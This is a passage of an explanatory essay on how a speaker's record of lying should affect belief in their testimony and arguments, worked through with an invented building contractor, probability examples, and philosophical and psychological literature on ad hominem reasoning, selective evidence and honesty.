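# How a Speaker's Past Dishonesty Should Affect Belief in What They Say Now

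## Claims, testimony and arguments

How far a speaker's past dishonesty should lower belief in what they say now is a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. Jurors, editors, investigators and people hiring a builder also face it in practice. People learn most of what they know from others, some of whom have lied before, and can check only a little of it. Liars say many true things and sometimes give excellent reasons for them, so never believing them is too crude a rule, but ignoring their record is no better. Much depends on what the speaker is offering, and one invented speaker can illustrate the differences.

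Suppose a building contractor once signed an inspection report stating that he had examined a roof when he had never gone up to look. Years later, a warehouse owner asks him whether a steel beam can carry a new floor.

He might simply say that the beam is sound.

He might instead hand over load calculations that anyone can redo. The floor and its contents will put 10 kilonewtons on each metre of the beam (a kilonewton is roughly the weight of 100 kilograms), and the beam spans 6 metres. The textbook formula for an evenly loaded beam resting on its two ends is the load per metre times the square of the span, divided by eight. This gives a peak bending moment of 45 kilonewton-metres, which determines whether the beam gives way. The limit for this beam in the manufacturer's table is 90 kilonewton-metres. The owner can measure the span, look up the limit and redo the arithmetic.

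The contractor might instead give the owner calculations based on measurements only he took. Suppose the beam has rusted, so the manufacturer's table no longer applies. The contractor opened the ceiling, measured the remaining steel, and closed the ceiling again. He reports 9 millimetres, which lowers the limit to 60, and the beam passes. If he had found 5 millimetres, the limit would be about 33 and the beam would fail. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the owner has only the contractor's word for the 9 millimetres.

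### What rests on the speaker

All three answers contain claims, which are statements put forward as true. The bare assurance is testimony, which is a claim offered for belief on the speaker's word. Philosophers have proposed narrower definitions. C. A. J. Coady's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out, requires among other things that the statement be evidence for what it states and that the speaker have the competence or authority to make it truly. Critics reply that a person whom everyone knows to be wildly unreliable can still testify, though without much effect. The broad definition is the useful one for the problem of the known liar, because the listener has to find out whether the liar's word has any value as evidence, and a definition should not settle that in advance.

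The contractor's calculation, which the owner can redo, is an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) describes an argument as having premises, which offer support, and a conclusion, which receives it. An argument is valid if the conclusion cannot be false while the premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Many good arguments are weaker and only make their conclusions more likely. In either case the premises support the conclusion, and the person who stated them is not one of the premises. *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments* (Aikin 2025) says that the point of giving an argument is to share the reasons, so that listeners need not take the speaker's say-so as the main one. Once the owner has measured the span and redone the calculation, they no longer have to rely on the contractor's word.

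The rusted beam is a mixed case, an argument with testimony among its premises. Aikin allows that the arguer's honesty matters again here, because the listener depends on the arguer to represent the evidence. Mixed cases are probably the most common, since few people who argue from a statistic, a document or something they saw can show the listener all of it. Even with the clean calculation, the contractor could mislead the listener by getting every figure right but not mentioning a water tank that hangs from the same beam.

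### Lies, errors and misleading truths

"Dishonesty" covers several kinds of conduct, and people also apply the word to things that were not dishonest. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that others will believe it. This follows what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) calls the traditional definition, which is the most widely accepted one. Under this definition, a true statement can be a lie if the speaker believes it is false. The entry's example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta is lying because he thinks the comrade is somewhere else, even though the comrade turns out to be in the cemetery.

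The contractor is in a similar position if the roof he never examined turns out to be in perfect order. He still falsely claimed to have looked at it, even if he argues that no harm was done, so the roof's condition doesn't affect how far a listener should trust his signature.

An honest error is a false statement that the speaker believed. If the contractor had climbed up, misread his gauge and reported the wrong thickness, he would have been wrong without lying. The error would still be a reason to doubt his skill or care, but the owner could guard against it by asking him to measure twice or use a better instrument, which would do little to prevent a lie. How confident he sounded would also affect how people judged him. In two experiments, *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) found that a mistake in testimony damaged witnesses' credibility more when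 they had been confident about the mistaken part. After an error, the less confident of two witnesses could seem more credible. The proposed explanation is that listeners try to work out how well a speaker's confidence tracks accuracy. That seems sensible, because a speaker who is hesitant when wrong has given some warning.

A misleading true statement is harder to classify. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on lying, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. Mary means to deceive John, yet she has said nothing she believes false. The contractor could do the same by saying that he has been in the building four times this year and has never seen a cracked beam, when he didn't look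 at a beam on any of those visits.

Some philosophers count such statements as lies, but the distinction is useful in practice. A person who misleads with truths may be taking great care not to state a falsehood. In that case, what he literally says remains fairly good evidence, but what he hints at or leaves out does not. A listener can then ask a direct question, such as "Did you see Valentino?" or "Did you look at the beams?" This is much less useful with someone who has a record of outright lies, because he may answer with another lie.

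### Honesty, competence and opportunity to know

A speaker's credibility is the degree to which his saying something is evidence that it is true. It depends on whether he says what he believes (honesty), whether he can judge such things correctly (competence) and whether he was in a position to find out (opportunity). Secular Frontier's *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* summarises a similar scheme by the evidence scholar David Schum, in which a listener asks whether the witness believes what he testified, whether his senses gave him evidence for that belief or he merely wished it true, and whether that evidence was accurate. These questions form a chain from the words back to the event, which Schum says "cannot be any stronger than its weakest link."

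A chain can easily be weaker than its weakest link. If three links each hold 90% of the time, independently of one another, all three hold only about 73% of the time.

Strength in one link does not make up for weakness in another. In *Assessing the Believability of Evidence*, Tecuci, Schum and colleagues (2016) warn intelligence analysts against the basic error of treating an informant's competence as evidence of credibility. (They use "credibility" in a narrower sense that excludes competence.) The contractor may have thirty years' experience and an excellent eye for steel, which is a reason to think he knows whether the beam is sound, but not that he will tell the truth about it. An honest apprentice will say what he believes about the beam but may not know enough to judge it.

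A past lie is mainly evidence about a speaker's honesty. The owner would be wrong to conclude that the contractor is a bad engineer because he signed a false report, since lying did not affect his ability to read a gauge. But the details of a lie can also give reason to doubt more than honesty. This contractor lied about having gone to look, so there is some reason to doubt whether he opened the warehouse ceiling at all, and therefore whether he had the opportunity to know what he now claims.

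Philosophers disagree about how much a listener should trust a speaker whose record he doesn't know. Reductionists, in the terminology of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on testimony, hold that the listener needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists hold that he may believe what people say unless he has a reason for doubt. This disagreement matters a good deal when a stranger gives directions in a foreign city, but much less when the speaker is a known liar, because both sides hold that a listener isn't justified in believing a statement if he has an unanswered reason to think it false or unlikely to be true. A relevant past lie can supply such a reason, but how strong a reason it supplies is a further question.

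### How much a statement should move a listener

Suppose that, of 100 beams of the same age and type, 80 are sound and 20 are not. (All the figures here are invented.) Before anyone has said anything about a particular beam, the chance that it is sound is 80 in 100. This is the prior probability, which is how likely a claim is before considering a given piece of evidence.

A careful and honest inspector now checks all 100 beams. He calls the 80 sound beams sound, but he misses the defect in 2 of the 20 bad ones and calls those sound too. He therefore says "sound" 82 times and is right 80 times. Once the owner has heard him call a beam sound, the chance that it is sound is 80 in 82, or about 98 per cent. This is the posterior probability, which is how likely the claim is given the evidence.

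The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The honest inspector says "sound" of every sound beam and of one bad beam in ten, so the ratio for his report of "sound" is 10.

The contractor, inspecting the same beams, also passes all 80 sound ones, but he passes 10 of the 20 bad ones, a few because he misses the defect and the rest because a pass is quicker and keeps the client happy. His ratio is 2. He says "sound" 90 times and is right 80 times, so his word raises the owner's confidence that a beam is sound from 80 per cent to about 89. His word is some evidence, but hardly enough for a floor that people will stand on.

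If the contractor passed every beam whatever its state, his ratio would be 1 and his word would be no evidence either way. The probability that the beam is sound would go back to 80 per cent. It would fall below 80 only if he were more likely to call a bad beam sound than a good one, and few liars behave that way. So a bad record normally removes some or all of the support that a speaker's word would have given, but it does not turn that word into evidence for the opposite. Aikin similarly argues that a claimant's conflict of interest does not make the claim false, but is a reason to look for corroboration that does not depend on the claimant's word.

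### Two opposite mistakes

One mistake is to reject a sound argument because a liar gave it. Saylor Academy's *Ad Hominem*, a textbook passage by Matthew J. Van Cleave, gives a classroom example about hypocrisy, but the same logic applies to lying. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when the same money, given to charity, could save children's lives. A student asked whether Singer gives his own money away, implying that the argument could be dismissed if he does not. It cannot, because its premises and steps are the same whatever Singer does with his income. In the contractor's case, this mistake could be dangerous. Suppose his calculation, which the owner could check in a few minutes with a tape measure and a table, had shown that the beam would fail. An owner who ignored it because the contractor is a known liar would be building a floor on an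 unsafe beam.

The opposite mistake is to accept a bare assertion as though the speaker's record did not matter. This often looks fair, because many people have learned to answer the argument and leave the person alone. They have learned that doing otherwise is an ad hominem, a reply that criticises the speaker in order to discredit what the speaker says (philosophers dispute exactly when such a reply is a fallacy). So when the owner brings up the old inspection report, the contractor can protest that this is a personal attack. It is, but it is also relevant, because he has offered only his word. Fallacy Files' *Argumentum ad Hominem* suggests asking whether the person is presenting reasons or the listener must take the person's word for something. In the second case, the person's credibility is a proper subject. Van Cleave says the same of the lawyer who asks a witness about cheating on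 her taxes.

The owner of the building with the rusted beam could make either mistake. An owner who distrusts the contractor may reject sound arithmetic along with the doubtful measurement. A more trusting owner may check the arithmetic, find no errors, and become more confident in the 9 millimetre measurement too, although arithmetic cannot confirm it.

A listener therefore does best to first separate what rests on the speaker's word from what can be checked, then establish what the earlier dishonesty was and how far it bears on the present claim. Only then can the listener decide how much less to trust the speaker's word, and add any other evidence. Courts and debates between AI systems have formal rules for versions of these steps, and they include an opponent who has a strong reason to bring up the earlier lie.

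## Sorting what rests on the speaker's word from what can be checked

A listener can list each premise in the speaker's case and each inference, which is a step from premises to a conclusion. The list also includes premises that the case needs but the speaker never stated. The listener then marks each item as something they can check now, something they can check with more time, effort or money, or something that rests on the speaker's word. The speaker's record of lying bears only on the items in the last group.

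The mark "can check at a cost" is temporary. Once the listener pays for the check, the line no longer depends on the speaker. If the listener decides the check isn't worth the money, the line rests on the speaker's word, and it is easy to forget this and feel reassured because somebody could have checked. The marks also depend on the listener. An engineer can confirm a bending formula at a glance, but someone who has forgotten their algebra may have to take it on trust.

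### The rusted beam, line by line

The contractor says the rusted beam will carry the new floor because 9 millimetres of steel remain. His argument depends on at least the following:

| What the case needs | How the owner could check it | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The floor and its contents put 10 kilonewtons on each metre | Add up the weight of the flooring and the goods | Now |
| The beam spans 6 metres | Use a tape measure | Now |
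| The peak bending moment is therefore 45 kilonewton-metres | Look up the formula and redo the sum | Now |
| A beam with 9 millimetres of steel left has a limit of 60 | Pay another engineer for an hour | At a cost |
| 9 millimetres were left where he measured | Reopen the ceiling and measure again | Speaker's word, unless the owner pays |
| He measured at the thinnest place, and nothing else weakens or loads the beam (unstated) | Reopen the ceiling and inspect the whole beam | Speaker's word, unless the owner pays |

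The contractor's false roof report gives the owner a reason to doubt the last two lines, but not the span or the formula. It also gives a reason to doubt the limit of 60 if the owner never hires the other engineer.

The list also shows how wrong the doubtful measurement would have to be before it mattered. On the contractor's figures, the limit falls in proportion to the steel and reaches 45, the most the floor will require, when 6.75 millimetres are left. The owner therefore only needs to believe that more than 6.75 millimetres remain. The gap between that and the reported 9 is a comfortable margin if the contractor might have misread the gauge, but much less comfortable if he might have lied, since he could have made up a reading as large as he needed.

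If the contractor prefers to mislead with truths, the main worry is what he left unstated. He may really have measured 9 millimetres, but only at the one spot the rust had not reached.

The same sorting works on very short arguments. In *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments* (2016), the philosopher Patrick Bondy describes two sisters, Marla and Carla. Marla accuses Carla of stealing her shoes, and Carla answers that she couldn't have, because she was asleep. Their mother can see without trusting Carla that someone asleep couldn't have stolen the shoes, but she has only Carla's word that she was asleep. She accepts that premise because she has never caught Carla in a lie and has often caught Marla. If Marla had offered the same defence, the inference would have been just as good, but their mother would have had less reason to accept the premise.

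### Why a checked argument no longer needs its author

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, explains in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) why the speaker matters so little once the listener has the whole argument. He imagines that Arthur hears a surprising statement about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and another from Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent with a long arrest record. Neither gives reasons, and Arthur thinks Barry's statement is 90 per cent likely to be true and Charles's 10 per cent. David and Ernie then each make a surprising statement about physics. David gives a detailed argument with references, while Ernie's argument contains several leaps of faith. Arthur again gives 90 per cent to David's statement and 10 per cent to Ernie's.

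Authority and argument look like equally strong evidence until Arthur asks for more information. Suppose he asks Barry and Charles for their reasons, and they give equally good technical cases with references that check out. He also asks David and Ernie for their credentials, which turn out to be about the same. Arthur should still believe David much more than Ernie, but Barry at most slightly more than Charles. Once someone fully knows the argument, the speaker's authority adds little, though someone who knows only the authority still has reason to hear the argument.

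Yudkowsky explains this with the example of a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. While it runs, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 90 per cent. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore put the chance at 9 per cent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should put it at 90 per cent, and learning that it is also night should not change that estimate, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler. Knowing that the sprinkler is running is therefore said to "screen off" the night.

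Truth, arguments and expert opinion form a similar chain. When a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who meet those arguments tend to come round to it. An expert's belief is a sign that good arguments exist somewhere. A listener who already has the arguments doesn't need the sign. In symbols:

P(claim is true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

The vertical bar means "given", so once we know the argument, learning the expert's belief doesn't change the probability of the claim.

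Lying breaks the connection between what a speaker believes and what he asserts. A listener who has only the assertion therefore has to work out whether the speaker believes it. If the listener also has the speaker's argument, he can assess the argument directly without first settling that question.

### Why the screening is only partial

Yudkowsky says the equation holds only if the listener has the full argument and can judge it. Arthur has to know enough to follow the technical cases, or they will only sound impressive to him. Some steps are also hard to write down, and judging them may take intuition from thirty years in the field. A good authority is also more likely to know of any opposing evidence, which a listener can't discover by studying the evidence the speaker used. Yudkowsky would therefore give a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes more weight than the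 same statement from himself, but only slightly more. When he found a minor mistake in one of Jaynes's books, he trusted the algebra over Jaynes's authority.

The story also assumes that Arthur can trust David and Ernie when they both assure him that they have given the best explanation they can. He needs that assurance before he can ignore who they are, but it is itself testimony. Arthur can't assume this if Ernie is a known liar, so "this is everything I have" should be sorted with the claims that rest on Ernie's word.

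The same essay's example of two dice fits this situation better than the sprinkler does. You can't infer anything about one die from the other unless you know their total. If the total is seven and one die shows a six, the other must show a one. The apparent strength of a possible deceiver's argument is like the total, because it depends partly on whether the claim is true and partly on how skilfully the speaker has selected and dressed up the material. A listener who learns that the speaker is very good at this should attribute less of that strength to the truth of the claim. So the speaker's record can matter more after the listener has heard the argument than before. It stops mattering only to the extent that the listener has ruled out tricks by checking the steps and looking for what is missing.

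### What an attack on the speaker can establish

Philosophers have debated much of this under the heading of ad hominem. In *Is there a Case for Ad Hominem Arguments?* (1984), Gary Jason, who defends the textbook view, describes the reasoning that textbooks condemn, which is that a claim is probably false because its advocates have bad traits.

The textbooks make an exception for witnesses. Jason (2011) says in *Does Virtue Epistemology Provide a Better Account of the Ad Hominem Argument?* that in testimony, in court or outside it, the person is the evidence. He limits the exception to traits that bear on the testimony. If Sue says she saw Fred rob a liquor store, her general honesty is relevant but her lack of compassion is not. Because people can seldom know whether a stranger is honest in general, Jason would rather have listeners look at things they can observe, such as where Sue stood,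 whether she had been drinking and whether her story is consistent. A documented lie partly answers that worry because it is a particular act that a listener can establish.

The textbook view has trouble with premises that the listener has not checked. In Jason's example from 1984, a spokesman against nuclear power says that one study shows nuclear plants to be more dangerous than coal plants, and that another shows coal alone can meet the country's energy needs. Jason holds that the spokesman's bias is no evidence about whether the studies show this, and that the listener ought to read them. He is right about the studies, since their contents do not depend on the spokesman's motives. But a listener who hasn't read them has only the spokesman's report of what they say. If he has misquoted studies before, that is a good reason not to rely on his report. Jason comes close to granting this in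 2011, when he says that a person too busy to examine the evidence is no longer evaluating an argument, only deciding whether to accept testimony. The textbook view works well enough if the witness exception applies to each statement that rests on the speaker's word, and not just to formal witnesses.

The philosopher David Hitchcock goes further, arguing in *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* (2007) that no such fallacy exists. He takes a fallacy to be a fairly common mistake in reasoning that tends to deceive. He points out that for most of its history, "ad hominem" meant arguing from what an opponent had already conceded, which is respectable. Textbooks began to use the phrase for personal attacks, and to call those a fallacy, only in the first half of the twentieth century.

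Hitchcock then looks at real attacks. In 2006 an executive of the Fur Council of Canada wrote to a newspaper about the actress Brigitte Bardot, who was campaigning against the seal hunt. He wrote that French courts had found her guilty of inciting hatred at least four times, so she was a poor teacher of compassion. Hitchcock finds no fallacy here. The press had reported no arguments from Bardot, only an appeal that got attention because she was famous, so it was fair to question her standing. In another case, a speaker on climate change showed a slide saying that nearly all critics of climate predictions had backers with much to lose. Hitchcock suggested to him that such a remark is usually a warning to examine the critics' arguments closely, and the speaker agreed that this was his point. Hitchcock considers attacks with no such purpose to be diversions, which may be objectionable but can't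 be bad reasoning because they aren't reasoning.

Hitchcock's examples show that textbooks often read personal attacks uncharitably, but they don't show that nobody mistakes such an attack for proof that a claim is false. The student who wanted to know whether Peter Singer gives his own money away seems to have made that mistake, and experiments on how people react to personal attacks are better evidence of whether people make it than a handful of letters. Even if the attacker only wanted to change the subject, a listener who goes from "he lied before" to "so this is false" has reasoned badly. Hitchcock himself says it would be a mistake to treat an allegation of bias as proof that a position is wrong.

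Aikin takes a position between these. He holds that a listener who relies on someone's word needs that person to be competent, sincere and fair to the other side, and that evidence against any of these weakens the support the person's word provides. An argument's validity does not depend on who gave it, but the listener's assessment of it may, and this matters a good deal when the speaker has lied before. The speaker may have used jargon to hide gaps in a long technical derivation, or left out a fact that would spoil the inference. Aikin's example is a college campus where young adults are carrying book bags. They are probably students, unless they are also wearing visitor badges, and someone who wants you to think they are students may not mention the badges.

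Even so, he advises people to avoid personal attacks when they have other evidence. People tend to find such attacks relevant when they hurt an opponent and irrelevant when they hurt a friend. Listeners can partly guard against this by writing the list before thinking about the speaker's record, because they then decide which lines rest on the speaker's word before they know which answer would be convenient.

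### Whether character can count against the reasoning itself

Virtue theorists of argument give character a larger role. They hold that good thinking comes from intellectual virtues, such as open-mindedness or reliable eyesight, and bad thinking from the corresponding vices. Battaly (2010), in *Attacking Character*, argues that this explains why some personal attacks are legitimate. If a doctor reached a diagnosis dogmatically, it is less likely to be true, and a patient should not believe it solely on her say-so. If she is merely cruel, that has a much less direct bearing on whether her diagnosis is true. Battaly concludes that even a legitimate attack never shows that a claim is false or entitles anyone to dismiss an argument, which the listener should still judge on its merits.

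The disagreement is about whether an attack on the speaker can weaken the step from premises to conclusion, or only the premises. Tracy Bowell and Justine Kingsbury, two critics of virtue theory, discuss an argument that Tom does not speak fluent German, because he is a New Zealander and only 2 per cent of New Zealanders do. The argument seems strong until one learns that Tom is New Zealand's ambassador to Germany. A listener who knows that the speaker enjoys tricking people has reason to suspect that the speaker has left out a fact like this. Bowell and Kingsbury say that this is a reason to doubt a hidden premise, that nothing unusual about Tom affects his chances of speaking German. Aberdein (2014), in *In Defence of Virtue*, replies that finding and judging hidden premises is part of judging the argument, so the speaker's character does bear on the argument.

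Which theory is right hardly matters to someone making the list. They give the hidden premise its own line, as a claim that rests on the speaker's word, so a trickster's record counts against it under either theory.

Aberdein's other examples are more useful as advice about where to look. In 2013 a Twitter account using the name of a left-wing British politician announced that 18 of the 29 ministers in the Cabinet were millionaires, and that they would get a tax cut of £42,000 the next day. In the claim about the ministers, "millionaire" meant someone who owns a million pounds, but the tax cut went to people who earn a million pounds a year, whom the Labour Party had also taken to calling millionaires. Aberdein says that the switch is easy to spot once one knows who was speaking. That seems right, and knowing the speaker helps readers decide where to check. But the check itself doesn't depend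 on the speaker, because a reader who had never heard of the account could have found the switch by asking what "millionaire" meant each time.

Bondy (2015), in *Virtues, Evidence, and Ad Hominem Arguments*, denies that virtue theory is needed for any of this. He considers it an ordinary fact about evidence that an unreliable speaker's word gives little or no support. He adds that vicious people sometimes give good arguments and virtuous people bad ones, so virtue cannot be what makes an argument good. It is more natural to say that open-mindedness is a virtue because it helps people find good arguments. This is a strong objection to virtue theory as an account of good argument, but it does not undermine Battaly's practical conclusion.

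### Hume on witnesses to miracles

In his essay *Of Miracles*, the philosopher David Hume asks whether it is more probable that a person reporting a miracle "should either deceive or be deceived" or that the event really happened. Buenting, in *The Rejection of Testimony and the Normative Recommendation of non-fallacious ad hominem*, reads this as an attack on the person and defends it as legitimate because the listener has only the witness's word. He compares it to cross-examination in Canadian courts, where a lawyer may challenge the witness's credibility as well as the witness's view of the event.

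But Buenting makes Hume's test stricter than it needs to be. He reads Hume as requiring a witness who could not possibly deceive or be deceived. Nobody meets that standard, so the listener can reject any testimony before hearing it. This test would also rule out a neighbour's report that it is raining, though Hume called reasoning from testimony common, useful and even necessary to human life.

The passages that Buenting quotes support a comparison instead. Suppose a witness would falsely report a miracle on one occasion in a thousand, and miracles happen on one occasion in a million. In a million occasions she would make about 1,000 false reports and at most one true one, so a listener should not believe her. With the same error rate, her word would be excellent evidence that a shop was open. Hume's argument is thus a case of the witness exception, and it also shows that the same doubt about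 a person can defeat one claim and barely weaken another.

### True premises from a known deceiver

A speaker who is known to deceive may still offer an argument whose premises all prove true when checked. If the argument is also valid, the listener should accept its conclusion. But if the premises only make the conclusion more probable, further evidence can make it improbable, so the speaker can still mislead by selective presentation, offering only the true facts or arguments that favour one side.

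Suppose the contractor is selling a method for repairing rusted beams. Two in three repairs last ten years if the method is good, and one in three if it is poor. The owner starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that it is good. The contractor has used the method on ten beams, and four of the repairs lasted while six failed. He takes the owner to see the four that lasted.

A repair is twice as likely to last if the method is good as if it is poor, so each repair that lasted has a likelihood ratio of 2. Each failure has a ratio of one half. Someone who knew about all ten repairs would multiply four 2s by six halves, get one quarter, and end up 20 per cent confident that the method is good. An owner who treats the four that lasted as a random sample multiplies only the four 2s, gets 16, and ends up 94 per cent confident. The contractor has said nothing false, and the owner has inspected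 every repair he mentioned.

What the owner should believe depends on how the contractor decided what to show. Suppose the owner knows there were ten jobs. If the contractor shows every success and no failures, the six jobs he didn't mention must have failed, and the owner should put the chance that the method is good at 20 per cent. If he instead always shows exactly four successes when he has that many, the owner learns only that at least four of the ten lasted. A good method would produce that result about 98 per cent of the time and a poor one about 44 per cent, a ratio of a little over 2, so the owner should put the chance that the method is good at about 69 per cent.

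This calculation adapts one by Zack M. Davis in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019). Davis uses a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one, and a reporter who sees ten flips and mentions three that landed heads. The chance that the coin favours heads is 89 per cent if the reporter chose those flips without regard to how they landed, and 6 per cent if the reporter mentions every heads and no tails. A listener who knows the reporter's rule can correct for it, but one who is wrong about the rule can reach a badly mistaken conclusion even if every statement they hear is true. Davis borrowed the coin from Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), which advises listeners to treat the speaker's choice to report a fact as evidence, and not just the fact itself.

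So a past deception can matter even when every premise is true, because it is evidence about how the speaker chooses which facts to report. An owner who has caught the contractor hiding failures before should give more weight to the 20 per cent answer than to the 94 per cent one.

A listener can infer something from missing evidence only if they know roughly how much evidence there was, whether the speaker had it, and whether the speaker would have shown it if it had been favourable. If two of the other six owners never let visitors in, the contractor's silence about those two means little. The owner can ask him how many of these repairs he has done and what became of the rest, but his answer would also rest on the word of a known liar. The owner would do better to look for invoices or building permits.

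A one-sided case can even lower belief in the claim it supports. Suppose the owner knows that the contractor did ten jobs and is showing all his successes. Five successes would leave the owner's estimate at 50 per cent, and four would lower it. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, makes the general point that a listener who expected a stronger case from a motivated speaker can reasonably treat a weak one as evidence against the claim.

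Some of what a selective speaker offers still deserves weight. Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" to dismiss any unwelcome fact. Someone who already knows the best evidence for their own side has no reason to suppose that an opponent is withholding more of it, so the opponent's facts should count in full. Selective evidence is most likely to mislead a person who is new to a question and has heard only one side.

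In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky is stricter about the conclusion such a speaker reaches. He contrasts a curious inquirer, whose conclusion depends on the evidence, with a clever arguer who works for the highest bidder and whose conclusion is evidence only of who paid more. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, objects that many false claims are hard to argue convincingly, so the arguer's success in doing so counts for something. The repair example supports this. A contractor who would show four successes whenever he could must still have four to show, and more than half the time a poor method would have left him with too few, so the owner ends at 69 per cent rather than 50.

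### When the listener cannot tell good arguments from bad

dkl9's point depends on the listener being harder to convince of false things than of true ones. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes what happens otherwise in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around imagined cosmic disasters, and found him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he felt stupid for having believed Velikovsky. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him too, and so it went on for several more rounds.

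Alexander resolved his doubts by reading other cranks. Many were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. The story of Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Most of these arguments had to be wrong, yet all of them had seemed close to proof, so he concluded that feeling convinced by an argument about ancient history told him nothing about whether it was true. He decided to accept what professional archaeologists say, and to nod politely at clever arguments against it without changing his mind.

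Being convinced by a skilled deceiver is good evidence for a claim only if the listener would be much less likely to be convinced were the claim false. Suppose the claim has a prior probability of 10 per cent. A listener who knows the field well might find the case convincing 90 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 10 per cent of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 9, so on being convinced this listener should move to 50 per cent. A non-expert might find the same case convincing 90 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 85 per cent of the time if it is false. The ratio is then about 1.06, so on being convinced the non-expert should move only to about 10.5 per cent.

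Alexander reserves this attitude for carefully built arguments in fields that he knows little about and that have a reputation for deceptive arguments. In most matters, he trusts his own reasoning. He also admits a drawback. People who never learn to distrust arguments in this way are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but they are also the ones who can discover that something everybody accepts is wrong.

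Readers disagreed with him in the comments. One, celandine13, argued that weird claims are often not so hard to judge. She would read a scholarly paper or two, look at how many people a study had tested, and check the arithmetic. She had caught arithmetic errors in a popular author's fitness books this way without being an expert on the subject. Another reader answered that he knew people with science doctorates who sounded just as sure and believed that global warming was a hoax. A third, Chris Hallquist, thought the real lesson was that anyone who accepts an argument without looking further is trusting its author to have the facts right and to have left out nothing important.

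Hallquist's remark applies to the list, since a listener who cannot follow an inference has to mark it as resting on the speaker's word, even if it is written out in full. So does a judge of a debate between AI systems that is too long to check. celandine13's approach can move some lines back to what can be checked. An owner who can't follow the contractor's treatment of the rust can still measure the span, and can test their own ability to judge such calculations by asking a second engineer to argue that the beam will fail. If both cases seem equally convincing, the owner should give the contractor's calculation no more weight than his bare assurance that the beam is sound.

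## Establishing the earlier dishonesty and judging how far it carries over

"He's a known liar" can refer to a forged contract last year or to a rumour about an expense claim twenty years ago. Before listeners let the accusation weaken their belief in claims that rest on the speaker's word, they should find out whether the earlier statement was false and whether the speaker knew it was. They should also find out who is making the accusation and what that person stands to gain, how often anyone has checked what the speaker says, and how closely the earlier situation resembles this one.

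### Whether it was a lie, and who says so

The listener first needs the earlier statement, as close to word for word as possible, because some accusations of lying turn out to be unfounded once the wording is known. If the contractor promised to finish a job in six weeks and took ten, his forecast was wrong, but he lied only if he never expected to meet it.

It is usually harder to establish that the speaker knew the statement was false. This is easiest when the statement is about the speaker's own actions, since the contractor can't have been mistaken about whether he climbed onto the roof. If he had gone up and reported that the roof was sound, and it had leaked a month later, he might have been lying, careless or unlucky. To decide which, the owner would need more evidence, such as a message the contractor sent a friend that same week saying the roof was rotten.

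People often learn of an old lie through someone else's testimony. Suppose the owner hears about the roof report from a rival who wants the warehouse job. The story may be true despite the rival's interest, but the owner has only one contractor's word against another's. The signed report and the building's record of who had the roof key that day would be better evidence. An admission from the accused contractor would also be strong evidence, because he has good reason to deny the story. Five people repeating the story add nothing if they all heard it from the rival. If the owner still can't tell whether the story is true, the alleged lie should count for less than a proven one.

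### How often anyone has checked

Two hypothetical contractors each sign 100 inspection reports, 5 of them false. One works for a city whose auditors recheck 40 per cent of all reports, and the other works for private owners who recheck 2 per cent. The auditors have about a 92 per cent chance of catching the first contractor at least once, while the owners have about a 10 per cent chance of catching the second. The two men are equally dishonest, but anyone who compares their records will probably hire the second, because his false reports are less likely to have been caught.

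The listener needs to know how many statements people checked as well as how many lies they found. A contractor who falsifies one report in twenty would pass two random checks about 90 per cent of the time, and twenty checks about 36 per cent of the time, so a short clean record is weak evidence of honesty. Checks are also seldom random. Politicians, litigants and people with enemies are checked far more often than a quiet colleague, and an investigator who already suspects someone will look hardest at the statements most likely to be false. A bare count of discovered lies is therefore a poor way to rank speakers, though this doesn't excuse the lies.

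Watching people also changes what they do. Time magazine reported on tests that the psychologist Mark May gave to 245 pupils at a Manhattan public school. When teachers watched closely enough to make cheating almost impossible, 3 per cent of the children still cheated. When the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention, the cheats passed notes.

Adults seem to care about exposure as well. In the usual laboratory cheating games, people don't lie more when the reward rises. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, attributed this to a fear of being exposed as a liar. When they changed the game so that honesty depended on a private thought the experimenter couldn't observe, people lied more. A contractor's honesty when city auditors were checking his work is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem that he would be honest about work hidden behind a closed ceiling.

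### Whether people who lie once lie elsewhere

In the 1920s May and another psychologist, Hugh Hartshorne, gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to lie, to steal, and to cheat in class, in games and on work done at home. They reported between 1928 and 1930 that a child's behaviour on one kind of test was a poor guide to their behaviour on another. The correlations between different kinds of test averaged about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was mostly a set of habits that children learn for particular situations.

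Later researchers found more support for a general trait. In 1963 Roger Burton reanalysed the data using only the more reliable tests and found that one common tendency could account for more than a third of the variation in the children's results. He still thought the situation mattered a good deal.

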